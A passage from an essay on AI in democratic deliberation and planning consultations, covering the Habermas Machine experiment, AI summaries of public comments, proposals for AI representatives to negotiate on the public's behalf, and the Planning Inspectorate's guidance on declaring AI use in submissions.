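A panel's power to suspend a system has to suit that system. A council panel could safely suspend PlanAssist. A panel for the liver scheme could not just stop the ranking, because surgeons have to transplant a donated liver within hours, so it would need the power to restore the previous version. For an electricity grid, if a new rule changed who loses electricity first, a panel could suspend the rule before it took effect.

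Such a panel could also block a good change. If clinicians discovered that the liver formula was harming a group of patients, some might die during a month's delay. To limit this risk, a suspension could lapse after 30 days unless an elected body or a regulator confirmed it. Clinicians could still make an emergency correction, provided they explained it to the panel within a few days. The panel would need its own expert and access to the version records, or it would depend on the people it was supposed to check.

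### Attempts to speed up deliberation

People take a long time to read each other's views and find wording they can accept, so some researchers have tried to give that work to AI. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiment involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in small groups that discussed public questions in writing.

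Each participant wrote a private opinion. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the statements that did best. Participants rated those statements, chose one and wrote criticisms, which the system used to draft a revised version.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together afterwards, which did not happen when people only exchanged views. The researchers repeated the process with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The system used a language model from 2022, so current models might well write better statements. But agreement on a statement is a weak test of deliberation, because people who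 still disagree about what to do can support the same vague wording. The groups also made no decisions that affected anyone's treatment or home.

In 2024, Ohren and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. They combined discussions led by human facilitators with a purpose-built AI platform, and added "meaningful frictions", interruptions that slow people down, bring out hidden assumptions and invite them to question the AI. They call this approach "democracy in the loop" because participants help to oversee the system as well as use it. They concluded that such tools should be flexible and open to challenge, and should not aim only for efficiency. Four exploratory workshops cannot show that friction leads to better decisions, but the idea fits the evidence that reviewers do better when they form their own view before seeing the AI's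 output.

AI can also summarise what thousands of people have written. The city of Fort Collins in Colorado used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, according to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a US policy institute. A city of that size would otherwise have struggled to read them all closely. Weinberg thinks the necessary tools already exist but public bodies lack the staff, purchasing rules and auditing skills to control them. There is also no established standard for certifying them.

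Weinberg's main worry about summaries is that they lose unusual views. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold their point into a general heading such as "community impact". Checking a random sample of 100 comments would not reliably reveal the problem, because the chance of the sample containing none of the 200 is about

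0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent.

Even a sample that contained one or two of them might not look unusual. Weinberg would let participants see how the tool had classified their comments and correct any mistakes. He would also require developers to show, in independent tests, that a tool preserves minority views as well as a human summary does.

Weinberg also doubts that faster processing always helps. A government could run 50,000 responses through AI in two days to meet a deadline and get a tidy report, but the respondents would have had no time to learn from each other or change their minds.

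### Can a prediction of consent replace consent?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a powerful company uses AI to obtain permits for an infrastructure project and displaces many people before they can respond democratically. The paper suggests creating AI representatives for the public that could negotiate limits on the project as fast as the company's AI could apply for permits.

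These representatives would draw on more than opinion polls. Edelman and colleagues describe an existing method in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. The participants then judge which of these values would be wiser to follow in a given situation. An AI representative could use the resulting map of values to respond to a new case, and would have to give reasons that people could audit. When researchers tried the method with a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

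The 89 per cent had taken part themselves and could see the result. They were not judging an agreement that an AI had reached on their behalf about a place where they lived. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical. They also acknowledge that representatives extrapolating from people's past preferences lack accountability and assume those preferences will stay the same.

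Greater accuracy would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a project would displace 2,000 people, and an AI predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether each would accept the compensation. It would be wrong about 100 people, and nobody would know which ones without asking. Even a perfect prediction would not give people the power to refuse. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her, because her consent gives the surgeon permission as well as revealing her preference.

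English law sometimes presumes consent. Since 2020, it has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have said otherwise. Parliament debated and passed the rule, the government publicised it, and nurses still consult the family. The presumption is acceptable largely because people had a chance to reject the rule and can still opt out at any time. An AI representative that approved a project within minutes would give local residents neither opportunity.

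Like an AI representative, a member of parliament may guess what constituents would want and vote the same evening without asking them. But voters chose that member and can remove them, and a legislature normally has time to hear objections. The public could also choose and dismiss AI representatives, which would make them more accountable. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals by some researchers for AI that would help voters delegate their votes. A person who uses such a system has at least decided to delegate. Similarly, a household that lets its electricity supplier turn down the heating for up to an hour has consented, within a limit it accepted.

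The permit example also has a much simpler solution. Permits take effect only with a public authority's approval, so the authority can require a 90-day wait before any permit to displace people takes effect, however quickly an AI prepared the application. Edelman and colleagues fear that countries that keep to a human pace will lose some of the advantages of AI. A country could avoid most of that loss by speeding up routine permits and keeping the delay for projects that are hard to undo.

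AI representatives could still be useful if they could object but not consent. One might read every application overnight, find a project that residents would probably oppose, and trigger a pause and a public hearing. If it was wrong, it would delay the project unnecessarily, which can harm people who need homes or electricity. But residents would make the final decision themselves or through someone they elected.

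### Planning consultations when both sides use AI

In English planning, AI tools already write part of the public debate, and other AI tools summarise it. Haycock notes that companies sell AI tools for writing objections. A resident might use AI to turn three sentences about a dangerous junction into 12 pages, which the council's software then reduces to one line. The longer version may only have added opportunities for mistakes.

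AI can add considerably to the work of reading public submissions. Suppose a disputed scheme used to attract 100 one-page letters, and an officer needs two minutes per page. Reading them takes 200 minutes, or less than half a working day. If the scheme instead attracts 300 submissions of 12 pages each because people use AI to write them, reading them takes 7,200 minutes, or 16 working days. The officer will be tempted to read a machine's summary instead.

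There is a good case for letting people use these tools. Developers have long hired consultants and lawyers to write their submissions. A resident with little time, poor English or no knowledge of planning law can now find the relevant policy and write a competent objection cheaply. An updated version of *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024), the Planning Inspectorate's guidance to people involved in its cases, accepted that AI could be helpful if people used it properly and openly. Haycock agrees that AI can bring in people who would otherwise not take part.

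The number of submissions should also matter less than people think, because planning decisions are not votes and one good argument can affect the result more than a hundred poor ones. But someone has to find the good argument. AI makes it easy to send many slightly different letters where neighbours might once have signed one, making it harder to tell how many people independently share a concern. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* warns that wordy AI text may hinder public participation as well as delay decisions. Applicants can produce such text too, and neighbours then have only a few weeks to read it.

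The Inspectorate has revised its guidance twice. In 2024 it asked people to name the AI tool and label any text the tool had produced. In February 2026 it made each party responsible for the accuracy of AI material and replaced the labels with a short statement. The version of 23 September 2026 no longer asks for the tool's name. The statement must now identify the passages or images concerned, as well as explain the use of AI and the checks made. If several experts contribute to a document, each one who used AI should declare it separately.

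Knowing which checks someone made is more useful to an inspector than knowing which company's model they used. The guidance also asks members of the public to keep their submissions focused. Because AI summaries must come with the original comments, an inspector can look up what residents wrote, but may not have time to read 300 documents.

The guidance is not legally binding, but an inspector can treat a party's improper use of AI as unreasonable behaviour, and that party may then have to pay some of the other side's costs. Separate advice allows inspectors examining nationally significant projects to reject a submission that does not declare its use of AI. This could exclude a resident who made a real point but did not know the rule, so inspectors should normally ask for the missing statement first. The guidance covers only the Inspectorate's own cases. Councils have to set their own rules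 for decisions on ordinary home extensions, where PlanAssist will search for neighbours' objections.

The Welsh Government's *How to use AI responsibly* (2026), published in June, advises people commenting on planning cases. It discourages long, generic text as less persuasive, and reminds people that they may have to explain their submission and answer questions about it at a hearing. Such questioning is a sensible check on machine-written arguments, but most small applications never have a hearing.

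Councils could reduce the pressure without banning AI. They could use a form to ask for the main objection in 200 words, with any supporting material in an appendix. At two minutes each, an officer could read 300 objections in about 10 hours. If the council then used AI to group them, it could publish the groups with links to the original comments and give residents a few days to report anything missing. A resident who used AI to write those 200 words would have the same chance of being understood as one who hired a consultant.
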